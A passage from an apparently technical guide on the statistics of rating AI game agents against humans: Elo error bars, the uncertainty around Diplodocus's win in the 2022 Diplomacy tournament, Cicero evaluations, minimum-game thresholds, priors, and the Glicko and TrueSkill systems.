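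A second experiment in the same arena compared two harnesses, the software through which a language model plays. Four matches shared each starting set-up, so Zhang and colleagues used a larger resampling unit, the whole set-up. In the game *Splendor*, one model's win rate was 58.3 percentage points higher with one harness than with the other, with a bootstrap interval of 50 to 75. That interval deserves little trust, despite being narrow, because it is based on only six set-ups. All six favoured the same harness. The probability of such agreement by chance, in either direction, is 2/64, or 0.03, which rises to 0.125 after correction for the four comparisons of this kind.

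The resampling unit has to be large enough to keep dependent games together and small enough to leave many units. On a public ladder, a session or a day is a reasonable choice. Straka and colleagues resample whole days of the Generals.io ladder.

### An error bar needs a zero point

The error of a single Elo rating is the error of its distance from the reference point that fixes the scale. For example, if A and B play 100 games against each other and nobody else and score evenly, the gap between their ratings has a standard error of 35 points. If A's rating is fixed at 1500, it has no error and B's has an error of 35. If their average is fixed at 1500 instead, each rating has an error of 17, although the games and our knowledge of the players are the same.

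A reader who sees the two errors of 17 might combine them as if they were independent and get √(17² + 17²), or about 25 points for the gap. The correct figure is 35, because with a fixed average, one rating can be too high only if the other is too low by the same amount. The full formula is

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Treating the errors of two ratings as independent can also overstate the error of the gap between them. Suppose A and B have played 1,000 games against each other, and the scale is fixed by a third player, C, who has played only 25 games, all against A. The error is then 69 points for A and 70 for B. Combining these as if they were independent gives 99 for the gap, but the actual error is 11, because the uncertainty about C shifts both ratings by the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

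In a large, balanced pool with a fixed average, the covariance matters less. For eight equally active players, ignoring it makes the error of the gap between two ratings only about 6% too small. When players have very different numbers of games, it is safer to calculate the error of the gap directly. This is easy with a bootstrap, which involves subtracting the two ratings in every resample and measuring the spread of the differences. Zhang and colleagues did this for the scores of their two best agents, which beat 75.6% and 75.4% of their opponents. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.6 to 9.3, so it is practically unknown which agent ranks higher.

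### Overlapping intervals

Two ratings can be statistically distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Many readers still compare ratings by checking for overlap, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this as the rule on Chatbot Arena, where models with overlapping intervals count as "statistically indistinguishable". A small example shows why the rule is wrong.

Suppose player A is rated 1660 and player B 1600, with independent standard errors of 20 points each. Their 95% intervals, 1621 to 1699 and 1561 to 1639, overlap by 18 points. The standard error of the difference between the ratings is √(20² + 20²), or 28.3 points. A's 60-point lead is 2.12 times that, so it is still significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03).

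The two intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds 2 × 1.96 × 20, or 78 points, but a lead is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 28.3, or 55 points. Checking for overlap therefore misses a significant difference when the lead is between 55 and 78 points. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference, because the error of a gap can't be larger than the sum of the two separate errors. This holds at least when the two players were chosen in advance.

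Another shortcut, checking only whether B's rating lies outside A's interval, is too lenient because it ignores the error in B's rating. With the same errors of 20 points, a lead of 40 passes this check, but it is only 1.4 times the standard error of the gap and could easily be luck (p = 0.16).

### The permanent noise of online Elo

All three methods apply to a batch fit. For online Elo, the size of the permanent noise can be calculated from the update rule.

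Consider a player of constant strength who meets opponents with correct, fixed ratings. Call the player's rating error e. When the rating is too high by e points, the expected score is too high by about c × e, where c = s(1 − s)/173.7 is the slope of the Elo curve. On average, each game therefore pulls the rating back toward its proper level by K × c × e. Luck pushes it away again. A single result without draws has a variance of s(1 − s), and the update multiplies the result by K, so each game adds K² × s(1 − s) to the variance. Together,

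new variance = (1 − Kc)² × old variance + K² × s(1 − s)

Once the rating has reached its level, the variance stays the same from game to game. Setting the new variance equal to the old one, and leaving out a very small term in K²c², gives

variance = K × s(1 − s)/(2c) = 173.7 × K/2

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 9.3 × √K. It doesn't depend on the number of games or, because s(1 − s) cancels, on the opponents' strength.

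| K | Standard deviation of one rating | Standard error of a gap | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 42 | 82 |
| 20 | 42 | 59 | 116 |
| 40 | 59 | 83 | 163 |

The last two columns assume that the two players' errors are independent. Draws reduce the error. If half the games between equal players are drawn, the error at K = 20 falls from 42 points to 29.

On a real ladder the opponents' ratings fluctuate too, but this changes little at ordinary values of K. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* tested the formula in simulations with 30 players. For an average K of 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave 1,762. At K = 60 the formula was less accurate, predicting 5,220 when the simulation gave 5,807.

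The same paper suggests calling one player better only if the gap is at least √(173.7 × K), or 59 points at K = 20. (It prints 90, which doesn't match its formula.) That gap is only one standard error, so the probability that the leader is the stronger player is about 84%, well short of the usual standard. Even this lenient test excludes most comparisons at the top of chess. In FIDE's March 2026 list, adjacent players in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart.

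Cortez and Tossounian point out that online ratings are slightly biased as well as noisy. In their two-player simulation, the stronger player's average rating was too high and the weaker player's too low, although the predicted scores were right on average. They used a very large K to make the bias visible, and it is small at normal values of K.

Anyone with the game records can avoid most of the noise by running a batch fit. If only the ratings are public, averaging a frozen agent's rating over a long period removes much of the noise, and the rating's movements over that period show its size.

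### What to report

Readers can judge a claimed lead only if they know how the ratings and errors came about. A report on a mixed ladder should therefore contain the following:

- The number of games for every participant, above all for the agent's closest rivals. A total for the whole ladder says little about a human with 13 games.
- The gap that the claim depends on, with an error calculated for that gap. Separate error bars for the two ratings are not enough.
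- The meaning of the ± sign. *RankJudge* states that its margins are 1.96 standard errors. Yang and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1389 ± 18 and GPT-5 at 1360 ± 17 without an explanation. Each model played 420 tournaments, and 347/√420 is 17, so these must be single standard errors. The lead of 29 points is then little more than one standard error of the gap. A reader who took the margins for 95% intervals would wrongly think it significant.
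- The method and the resampling unit. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, a site that ranks image and video generators by votes, say that they use sandwich errors. What they describe is a kind of bootstrap that takes the lowest and highest of 100 resampled ratings as the limits. Such a range typically extends about 2.5 standard errors to each side, wider than the 95% interval that their table promises.
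- The treatment of draws. Leaving out the draws from a match with 32 wins, 18 losses and 50 draws raises the gap from 49 points to 100. *What Wins a Vote?* leaves them out. Jiang and colleagues enter every vote twice, so that they can give one copy of a tie to each side. This leaves the ratings unchanged, but an error formula applied to the doubled data would give margins 1.41 times too small unless each copy had half the weight.
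- The games left out, with the reason and the number. Unfinished games, games against second accounts and games from a test period can all change a lead, especially if somebody decides about them after seeing the results.
- The raw results: who played whom, when, in which session or match, and with what outcome. With these, other people can choose a different unit or K-factor and check whether the lead survives.

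## What did the 2022 Diplomacy tournament show?

A version of Diplodocus, an agent that a team based mostly at Meta built, came first in the 2022 Diplomacy tournament. It was clearly strong compared with the people who took part. But its 19-point lead over the human in second place has a standard error of about 66 points, so the probability that the agent was the stronger of the two is only about 61%.

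### The four agents

Diplomacy's map of Europe has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. All players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so a player without allies rarely does well. When players can't talk, they can signal their intentions only through their moves, and an agent that learned the game only by playing copies of itself may signal in ways that people don't understand.

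For this reason, Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus in games against itself but penalised it for straying from a model of human play, which they had built from about 46,000 online games. The penalty was stronger for Diplodocus-High than for Diplodocus-Low. For comparison, the team also entered BRBot, which had learned to do as well as possible against six imitations of human players, and DORA, which had learned without human data and finished 32nd.

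### How the games ran

The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and the site webDiplomacy. They had five minutes per turn. To keep games to a few hours, the rules gave each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of every game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913 on. Players knew these odds but not which turn would be last.

The outside contractor that ran the games applied the stopping rule incorrectly in roughly the first 80. About half the games still running in 1909 should have stopped by 1911 (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), but more did. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected the error as soon as they found it, but it had already affected up to 40% of the tournament. All seven players in a game shared the same ending, so the mistake did not obviously favour anyone, although the agents had trained for the intended schedule.

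If nobody had won when a game ended, the players shared one point in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. Suppose five survivors hold 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres. The squares add up to 300, so the leader gets 144/300, or 48%, and the runner-up gets 33%. The average score across all seven players is always 1/7, or 14.3%.

### How the rating method works

An average score takes no account of the opponents or the starting country. To correct for both, Bakhtin and colleagues extended BayesElo, a rating program for two-player games that also estimates the advantage of moving first. Their generalised Elo formula adds the country's advantage to the player's rating:

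expected share = 10^((r + b)/400) / (sum of the same term over all seven players)

where r is the player's rating and b is the advantage of the country, both in Elo points. They fitted all the ratings and the seven country advantages together.

| Country | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|
| France | +59 |
| Turkey | +27 |
| Germany | +18 |
| Russia | −16 |
| Italy | −21 |
| Austria | −24 |
| England | −43 |

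Among seven equal players, the one playing France would expect 19.7% of the point and the one playing England 11.0%. The difference is 102 Elo points, more than five times the agent's lead over the second-placed human. Someone who plays only 13 games can't get each country equally often, so correcting for country matters. The correction is also uncertain, because each country's advantage is estimated from 200 results and has an error of about 20 points, though much of this error averages out for a player who has had several countries.

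The ratings look high for the scores because they correct for the strength of opponents. Against six opponents rated 0, a player with Diplodocus-High's rating of 181 should take 32% of the points. Diplodocus-High took 27%, which fits opponents rated about 40. Some of the most active humans were also among the strongest, so the typical opponent was better than the typical participant.

The prior on the ratings is weak, but it still pulls a rating toward 0 more strongly after 13 games than after 50.

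The Elo order differs slightly from the order by average score. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and the second-placed human 25%, yet the human has the higher rating. Two other people averaged more than either Diplodocus agent, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game. They don't appear in the Elo table, which includes only participants who played at least five games.

### Turning score errors into Elo errors

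The published table gives a standard error for each average score but none for the Elo ratings. The same issue came up in the 2019 reviews of DipNet, an earlier Diplomacy agent, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One reviewer asked for the standard deviations of the ratings. Another thought the evaluation was good enough because the agents differed so much in skill, but warned that stronger agents might need a different evaluation.

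Dividing the published score errors by the slope of the expected share gives an estimate of the missing Elo errors. For an expected share s, the slope is s(1 − s)/173.7, as in the two-player formula. For a score of 27%, it is 0.27 × 0.73/173.7 = 0.00113, so one Elo point corresponds to about 0.11 percentage points of score, and an error of 4 percentage points is about 35 Elo points. For the human in second place, the slope is 0.00108, so an error of 6 percentage points is about 56 Elo points.

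The table below does this for the top eight. The last two columns compare each player with Diplodocus-High.

| Player | Games | Average score | Elo | Error in Elo points | Lead of Diplodocus-High | Probability that Diplodocus-High is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 35 | – | – |
| Human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 56 | 19 ± 66 | 61% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 36 | 29 ± 50 | 72% |
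| Human | 7 | 22% ± 9% | 138 | 91 | 43 ± 98 | 67% |
| Human | 57 | 22% ± 3% | 136 | 30 | 45 ± 47 | 83% |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 39 | 62 ± 53 | 88% |
| Human | 8 | 18% ± 8% | 102 | 94 | 79 ± 101 | 78% |
| Human | 51 | 17% ± 3% | 96 | 37 | 85 ± 51 | 95% |

Each ± is one standard error. The agent's lead of 19 points over the second-placed human has a standard error of √(35² + 56²), or 66 points, so the lead is 0.29 standard errors. A normal distribution has 61% of its area below that point, which gives the agent a 61% chance of being the stronger player if the two were equally likely to be stronger before the tournament. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −110 to 148 points, so either player could be much better than the other.

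The human with 57 games is a better comparison, because that player's rating is even more precise than the agent's. The agent leads by 45 points, with a standard error of 47 and a 95% interval from −46 to 136. It is probably stronger than this person, but there is a one-in-six chance that it isn't. Even the agent's 85-point lead over the human in eighth place is not significant at the 5% level, because it is only 1.67 times its standard error.

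These figures are approximate. The published scores and errors are rounded to whole percentages, so "6%" could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%. Across the range of errors that rounding allows, the first probability varies only from about 60% to 63%. The calculation also treats the two players' errors as independent. When the players meet in the same game, a high score for one leaves less for the other, which makes the error in the gap between their scores slightly larger. This hardly matters, because the second-placed human probably met Diplodocus-High in only three or four of the 13 games.

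As in two-player matches, the conversion is least reliable for very low scores. The human in last place averaged 1% ± 1% over seven games. At that level, one percentage point corresponds to about 175 Elo points, and even that is a rough guess, because it is hard to tell from seven scores close to zero how much the player's results vary.

### How many games would have been enough?

Multiplying each error by the square root of the number of games gives the error after a single game: about 249 points for Diplodocus-High and 200 for the second-placed human. If both played n games, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(249² + 200²)/√n, or 319/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 19 points, the gap has to be 2.80 times its standard error:

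games needed by each player = (2.80 × 319 / 19)² ≈ 2,200

If the human's scores varied as much as the agent's, each would need about 2,700 games. A reasonable estimate is two to three thousand games each, compared with the 50 and 13 they played.

An agent could play that many games, but a person hardly could. At three hours per game, 2,200 games would take more than three years of 40-hour weeks, and the player's strength would probably change in that time. Even if the agent alone played unlimited games, the error in the gap would fall only from 66 points to 56.

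If the true difference between the agent and the 57-game human is 45 points, about 440 games each would be enough to confirm it.

### What the authors concluded

Bakhtin and colleagues cautioned that, given the large error margins, the results "do not conclusively demonstrate that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players". They also said that the tournament alone does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. Both statements agree with the figures above. Diplodocus leads BRBot by 62 points with an error of 53, and a gap that large would arise by luck between equal agents about 24% of the time.

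They did claim that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the expert players in this pool, and the evidence for that is better. Diplodocus-High scored 27%, more than three standard errors above the 14.3% an average player would score. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, a rating of 112, would put it sixth in the table. Diplodocus-Low, a closely related agent, scored almost the same over another 50 games. "At least" is a little too strong if it refers to every expert, since the agent could still be weaker than the human who played 57 games or the one in second place.

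Bakhtin and colleagues published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2023. They report the main results in the abstract: both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. The abstract doesn't mention the error margins, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily overestimate how certain the first-place ranking is.

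In late 2022, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the strategy of Cicero, a later Diplomacy agent from Meta. One of Cicero's developers replied in the comments that Diplodocus had placed first in a 200-game tournament in January 2022, and cited an expert who considered it one of the five best no-press players, if not the best. The developer gave no error margins or game counts for individual players, but linked to the game records on webDiplomacy, which would let others check the ratings.

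### Evidence from agent games and experts

Bakhtin and colleagues had two further kinds of evidence. The first came from games without humans. They tested each agent in 1,000 games, drawing all seven players of each game at random from a pool of that agent and eight others, most of which relied on imitations of human play.

| Agent | Score against other agents | Score against humans |
|---|---|---|
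| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% |

In these games among agents, Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 10 percentage points, about seven times the error of the difference, which is enough to conclude that it is stronger in this setting. Its lead in the tournament against humans was only 4 points, with an error of nearly 6. That is too uncertain to show which agent is stronger against humans, but it is compatible with a true lead of 10. The two Diplodocus agents swapped places between the tests, and neither difference was large enough to show which is stronger.

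The agent games help little in comparing Diplodocus with the best humans, because no humans played in them. An agent can do poorly against other agents and still do very well against people. SearchBot scored only 7% in its own test against other agents, half of what an average player would get. But *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that the same agent played anonymously on webDiplomacy and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on Ghost-Rating, the site's Elo-like system.

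The second kind of evidence was the judgment of three expert players. Each expert studied seven games by each of the four agents, one game per country, without knowing which agent was playing. No two experts studied the same game, so together they covered 84 of the 200 games.

All three experts named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest. This is limited support, because two of the four agents were versions of Diplodocus, and three people choosing at random would all pick one of them one time in eight. The experts also disagreed about which version was stronger. Two chose Diplodocus-Low, which one of them called "exceptional", while the third chose Diplodocus-High and described Diplodocus-Low as "very weak". One of the two who chose Diplodocus-Low ranked the tournament winner third, just behind BRBot.

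Some of this disagreement may come from the games, since seven games are a small sample and each expert had a different one. The reviews do include useful comments on how the agents play. One expert noticed, for instance, that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, a weakness that regular opponents could learn to exploit. But the experts had to choose between agents and did not rank them against leading human players, so their verdicts can't show how the agents compare with those players, which the tournament also left open.

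### Other tests against humans

Before the tournament, Meta's researchers had tested an agent against leading players in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), they invited top webDiplomacy players to play ten games each, and five accepted, including the one ranked first. None of the five won more often than they lost. The paper notes that no single player had enough games for a statistically significant result; ten two-player games leave an error of about 110 Elo points. The advantage of this test is that its players were already known to be among the best, while the Diplodocus table doesn't identify its human players.

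Cicero, which came after Diplodocus, plays the full game and negotiates with the other players in English. Each of its two main tests against humans had fewer games than the 50 that Diplodocus-High played.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, in which Cicero played 40 games in an online league without the other players being told which games included an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which the paper describes as more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the six opponents share the rest: (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4. A more useful comparison is with 14.3%, the score of an average player. If Cicero's scores had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, as the leading Diplodocus players' scores did, the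 standard error of its average is about 4 points. Its average is then almost three standard errors above 14.3%, which is good evidence that Cicero was better than the average player.

Cicero's rank depends heavily on which players are included. It was tenth of all 83 players, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. Among the 46 players with more than one game it was fourth, which is the basis for the paper's statement that it ranked in the top 10%. Among the 19 with at least five games it was second, behind a human who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. With the same assumption about variation, the human's lead of 9.2 percentage points has an error of about 8.5 points. The league therefore doesn't show that this person was better than Cicero, just as the Diplodocus tournament doesn't show that the agent was better than the human in second place.

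Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, with 21 participants. Players could enter up to six games and were scored on the average of their best three. This rule favours those who play more games, because they have more chances of a lucky result. Only six participants played at least five games.

The second test was independent of Meta. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four humans faced several copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 games, and the researchers concluded that this "strongly suggests that Cicero has super-human strategy". But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they and the humans had been equally strong. With equal strength, they would have won 20 or more by luck about 1% of the time. The starting countries probably don't explain the result, since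 humans played France, the easiest country, 14 times, and an even split would have given it to them about ten times.

This is good evidence that Cicero plays better than the average participant in those games. It is much weaker evidence about how Cicero compares with the best humans, because the result pools 69 human entries and no individual has a rating. The tournament also differed from a ladder on which one agent meets six people. On average, four of the seven players were copies of the same program, which may cooperate more easily with each other than with a human. The human players knew that bots were present, became good at spotting them and lied to them more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues list the small number of games, all played at a fast pace, among the limitations of their study.

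## How can players with very different numbers of games be compared?

An AI agent can play day and night, so it can play many more games than a person. In two months on the Generals.io ladder, the agent played 1,147 rated games. Among the ten highest-rated players, the next most active had 403, as Straka and colleagues note. Most of the agent's extra games do little to show whether it is better than a particular human, because the chance error in the gap between two ratings depends mainly on the player with fewer games.

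Suppose an agent has played 1,000 games and a human 20, all against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known. In a batch fit,

standard error of the gap = 347.4 × √(1/1,000 + 1/20) = 78.5 points

If the agent kept playing forever, the first fraction would fall to zero and the error would drop to 77.7. Twenty more games by the human would instead cut the error to 56.

| Human's games | Error of the gap, agent with 1,000 games | Error of the gap, agent with unlimited games |
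|---|---|---|
| 7 | 132 | 131 |
| 20 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 36 | 35 |
| 400 | 21 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 11 |

It hardly matters whom the human played. Twenty games directly against the agent also leave an error of 77.7 points.

The agent's long record is more useful for comparing it with people in general. If it played its 1,000 games against 50 humans, 20 games each, the players' good and bad luck largely cancels out, and the error of its lead over their average is 11 points. But a claim to beat the best humans is about individuals, and most individuals on a public ladder have short records. Of the 14,613 other players in the Generals.io recomputation, 2,229 had at least 20 games and 571 had at least 100. About 85% had fewer than 20 games, and the error of any comparison with one of them is more than 78 points.

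### Which players each method favours

Ranking by average score favours people with few games. Luck spreads short records more widely than long ones, so newcomers fill both ends of the list. The person who averaged 35% over two games in the 2022 Diplomacy tournament is an example. With a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points per game, that score is 1.2 standard errors above an average player's after two games, but would be 5.9 above it after fifty. About one average player in eight would do that well over two games, and 18 people in the tournament played only one or two. (The scores don't follow a bell curve, so one in eight is a rough figure.)

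A conservative rating has the opposite effect. It subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty, usually three standard errors, from the estimated skill. With the errors from the example above, the agent loses 3 × 11 = 33 points and the human with 20 games loses 3 × 77.7 = 233. The human therefore needs an estimate 200 points above the agent's to match the agent's conservative rating. A player 200 points stronger than the agent would be expected to score about three points out of four against it.

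This can reverse the order. Suppose the estimates are 1700 for the agent and 1750 for the human. The conservative ratings are 1667 and 1517, so the agent ranks first by 150 points. But the human's estimate is 50 points higher with an error of 78.5, so if nothing else is known about the two, the human has about a 74% chance of being the stronger player. A conservative rating sensibly keeps lucky newcomers off the top of a list, but a lead in conservative rating may only reflect that one player has played more games.

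Online Elo also holds back strong newcomers, because every rating starts from the same value and climbs only gradually. Take a player whose true level is 2000 and who starts at 1500, against opponents correctly rated 1500. The player scores 0.947 per game on average, and at first the formula expects 0.5. With K = 10, the rating therefore climbs by about 4.5 points per game. At 1700, the expected score is already 0.760 and the climb has slowed to 1.9 points. Adding up these steps gives the number of games needed to reach each level:

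| Displayed rating | Games at K = 10 | Games at K = 20 | Games at K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| 1700 | 69 | 34 | 17 |
| 1800 | 143 | 71 | 36 |
| 1900 | 307 | 154 | 77 |

After about 70 games at K = 10, the player is still 300 points too low. Matching the player with stronger opponents as the rating rises speeds up the climb. If every opponent has the player's current rating, reaching 1900 at K = 10 takes about 130 games instead of 307.

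FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives an older rule of thumb that an established player's rating "turns over" in about 75 games at K = 10 and 30 games at K = 25. Between nearly equal players, about a third of an old error remains after that many games. Straka and colleagues give a rating's memory as 400/K games, which is a looser guide because more than half of an old error remains at that point.

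A higher K lets a rating reach a player's level in fewer games but makes it permanently noisier, with a standard error of 59 points at K = 40 and 29 at K = 10. The choice of K matters whenever researchers recompute a ladder by starting all players at the same rating. In the Generals.io recomputation at K = 10, a very strong human with 70 games could be rated hundreds of points too low, while the agent had more than enough games to reach its level.

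### Minimum numbers of games

The simplest solution is to leave players off the list until they have played enough games. Chess organisations combine such thresholds with special rules for newcomers. The table gives the current rules from FIDE's regulations and Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | FIDE | Lichess |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | After 5 games against rated opponents, within 26 months | At once, 1500 ± 1000 |
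| Limits on the first rating | At least 1400, at most 2200 | None stated |
| Treatment of newcomers | K = 40 until they have played 30 games | A question mark while the rating deviation is above 110 |
| Place on the leaderboard | No separate minimum for the list | 30 rated games, one of them in the last week, and a deviation below 75 (65 in chess variants) |

Lichess assigns each rating a standard error, called the rating deviation. A player needs roughly 10 games against evenly matched opponents with reliable ratings to bring the deviation below 110, and 21 to bring it below 75. The deviation grows when the player stops playing, so an established rating can become provisional again after about a year without games.

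FIDE's rules for a first rating are deliberately cautious. If a newcomer wins all five games against opponents rated 2000, FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which makes the score 6 out of 7 and the average opponent's rating 1943. FIDE's table converts a score of 86% to a lead of 309 points over that average, for a total of 2252. FIDE caps first ratings at 2200, so the newcomer gets 2200, and even one of world-champion strength could get no more.

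Another FIDE rule limits how much a very active player's rating can change in a month. If K times the number of games played that month exceeds 700, FIDE lowers K to the largest whole number that keeps the product within 700. An AI agent that played 70 games in a month would have a K of at most 10. If it played 1,000, its K would be zero and its rating would not change.

Thresholds are easy to understand and check, but they are crude. A list with a 30-game minimum leaves out a player with 29 games and includes one with 30, although their ratings are almost equally reliable. Passing the threshold also doesn't make a rating precise. The standard error is about 155 points after 5 games and still 63 after 30. If two Lichess players just meet the deviation limit of 75, the difference between their ratings has a standard error of 106 points, so a 200-point lead would not quite be statistically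 significant.

A threshold also affects how many games people play. In earlier cycles of the chess world championship, one player could qualify on rating alone for the Candidates Tournament, which determines the title challenger, after playing a minimum number of classical games. Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification* reports that this route caused controversy for years and that FIDE has removed it for 2028. Such a rule gives a highly rated player a reason to seek more games before the deadline and to stop playing once they reach the minimum.

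### What a prior does to a short record

Unlike a threshold, a prior keeps everyone on the list and only pulls thinly supported ratings toward the average. If both the prior and the chance error follow bell curves, the share of the estimated distance from the average that a player keeps is

share kept = spread² / (spread² + error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of players' true strengths that the analyst assumes, and the error is the standard error of the player's rating.

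The Diplomacy table lists one human at 138 after 7 games and another at 136 after 57, with errors of about 91 and 30 points. Bakhtin and colleagues assumed a prior with a spread of 350 points, so the first player keeps 350²/(350² + 91²), or 94%, of the rating they would have without a prior, and the second keeps 99%. Without the prior, their ratings would be 147 and 137. With a spread of 100, the first player would keep only 100²/(100² + 91²), or 55%, and the second 92%, which would put the second player 45 points ahead.

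| Participant | Games | No prior | Spread 350 | Spread 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 183 | 181 | 163 |
| Human | 13 | 166 | 162 | 126 |
| Human | 7 | 147 | 138 | 81 |
| Human | 57 | 137 | 136 | 126 |

The column for 350 shows the published ratings. The other columns are approximate because the calculation treats each player separately. With the same games but the narrower prior, the agent's lead over the human with 13 games almost doubles, and the probability that the agent is stronger rises from 61% to about 73%.

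A standard deviation of 100 points or less for true strengths fits this pool much better than one of 350. With a standard deviation of 350, the best and worst of 43 participants would typically be about 1,500 points apart. The published ratings span only 368 points, and some of that is chance error. Bakhtin and colleagues correctly describe their prior as weak. In a two-player game, a standard deviation of 350 has about as much influence on a rating as one drawn game against an average opponent, while a standard deviation of 100 has about as much as twelve.

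A narrow prior can still be unfair, because it treats every participant as a random member of the same pool. It pulls a world-class player with seven games toward the average just as hard as an amateur with the same score. On a mixed ladder, that helps the agent against the very people whose strength is in question. An analyst who knows that some of the humans are experts could give them a higher starting average, based on their results elsewhere. The analyst has to choose that average before the games, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to move the humans up or down at will. Running the fit with two or three prior spreads is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the order at the top depends on the choice of spread.

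### Glicko and the rating deviation

Elo's fundamental weakness, according to the statistician Mark Glickman in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. He had invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to correct this. It gives each player a rating, r, and a rating deviation, RD, which is the standard error of the rating. A player's rating changes more after a game if the player's own RD is large, and less if the opponent's RD is large.

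The ICCF, the federation for correspondence chess, uses an extension of Glicko. It explains the second rule by noting that a result against an opponent whose rating is based on few games is weak evidence of a player's own strength (ICCF, 2025).

Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas. Without the allowance for playing White, and for a single game, they are

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q² × (opponent's RD)² / π²)

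E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (r − opponent's rating)/400))

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E))

new rating = r + q × (new RD)² × g × (actual score − E)

where q is ln(10)/400, or 0.00576. The factor g is close to 1 for an opponent with a reliable rating and shrinks as the opponent's RD grows. E is the expected score, which g pulls toward one half.

Suppose a human rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats an agent rated 1700 with an RD of 30. Players would have roughly these RDs after three games and 130 games, respectively.

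- The agent's rating is reliable, so g is 0.995, and the human's expected score E is 0.241.
- The human's RD before the game corresponds to 1/200² = 0.0000250. The game adds 0.0000060, and 1/√0.0000310 gives a new RD of 180.
- The rating rises by 0.00576 × 180² × 0.995 × 0.759, or about 140 points, to 1640.

By the same formulas, the agent loses 3 points and its RD stays at 30. Ordinary Elo with K = 20 would have moved each player by 15 points. If the rating of the human's 1700-rated opponent had also been uncertain, with an RD of 300, the human would have gained 101 points instead of 140.

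Uncertainty also grows while a player is away. After each rating period, typically a month, the original Glicko system replaces RD with √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350. If c is set so that an RD of 50 takes 100 idle months to reach that maximum, c is 34.6, and ten idle months raise the RD from 50 to 120. This increase makes sense for people, who get rusty or learn new ideas, but c should be zero for a frozen agent, which does neither.

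Glicko replaces a fixed threshold for games played with a gradual measure of uncertainty, the RD. The Free Internet Chess Server's *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System* gives this as the reason for adopting Glicko. The server had previously labelled everyone with fewer than 20 games "provisional" and used a separate formula for them. But the RD helps only if people use it. A list sorted by r alone shows a player with an RD of 200 next to one with an RD of 30 as if their ratings were equally reliable.

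Glicko also has practical weaknesses. It is meant to rate all games of a period together, but Lichess updates ratings after every game. The blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* argues that this departs from the published method and that the ratings swing widely after upsets. Glicko-2, the later version, adds a third number, volatility, for how erratic a player's results are. A run of bad results raises the volatility, which makes the wins that follow count for more. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) point out that this can reward deliberate losses, and that players of *Pokémon Go* exploited it.

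### TrueSkill and OpenSkill

Microsoft developed TrueSkill for the video game *Halo*, where more than two players can compete at once. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which correspond to Glicko's rating and RD. In each contest, a player's performance is their skill plus some luck, and the finishing order shows who performed better. Ebtekar and Liu explain that a player has only one performance per contest in this model. A lucky game against six opponents therefore counts as one piece of luck rather than six.

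TrueSkill is harder to follow than Elo or Glicko. It repeats an approximate calculation until the ratings settle, and Ebtekar and Liu know of no proof that a player can never gain by losing. They also note that TrueSkill doesn't limit how far one freak result can move a rating. Their system, Elo-MMR, does this by assuming that very good and very bad days are more common than a bell curve predicts.

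OpenSkill belongs to the same family, and Generals.io uses it for its public ladder. The site shows μ − 3σ as a number of "stars". In the recomputation by Straka and colleagues, everyone starts with μ = 50 and σ = 16.7, so a newcomer has 50 − 3 × 16.7 ≈ 0 stars. If playing more games lowers σ to 3 while the skill estimate μ stays at 50, the player has 41 stars.

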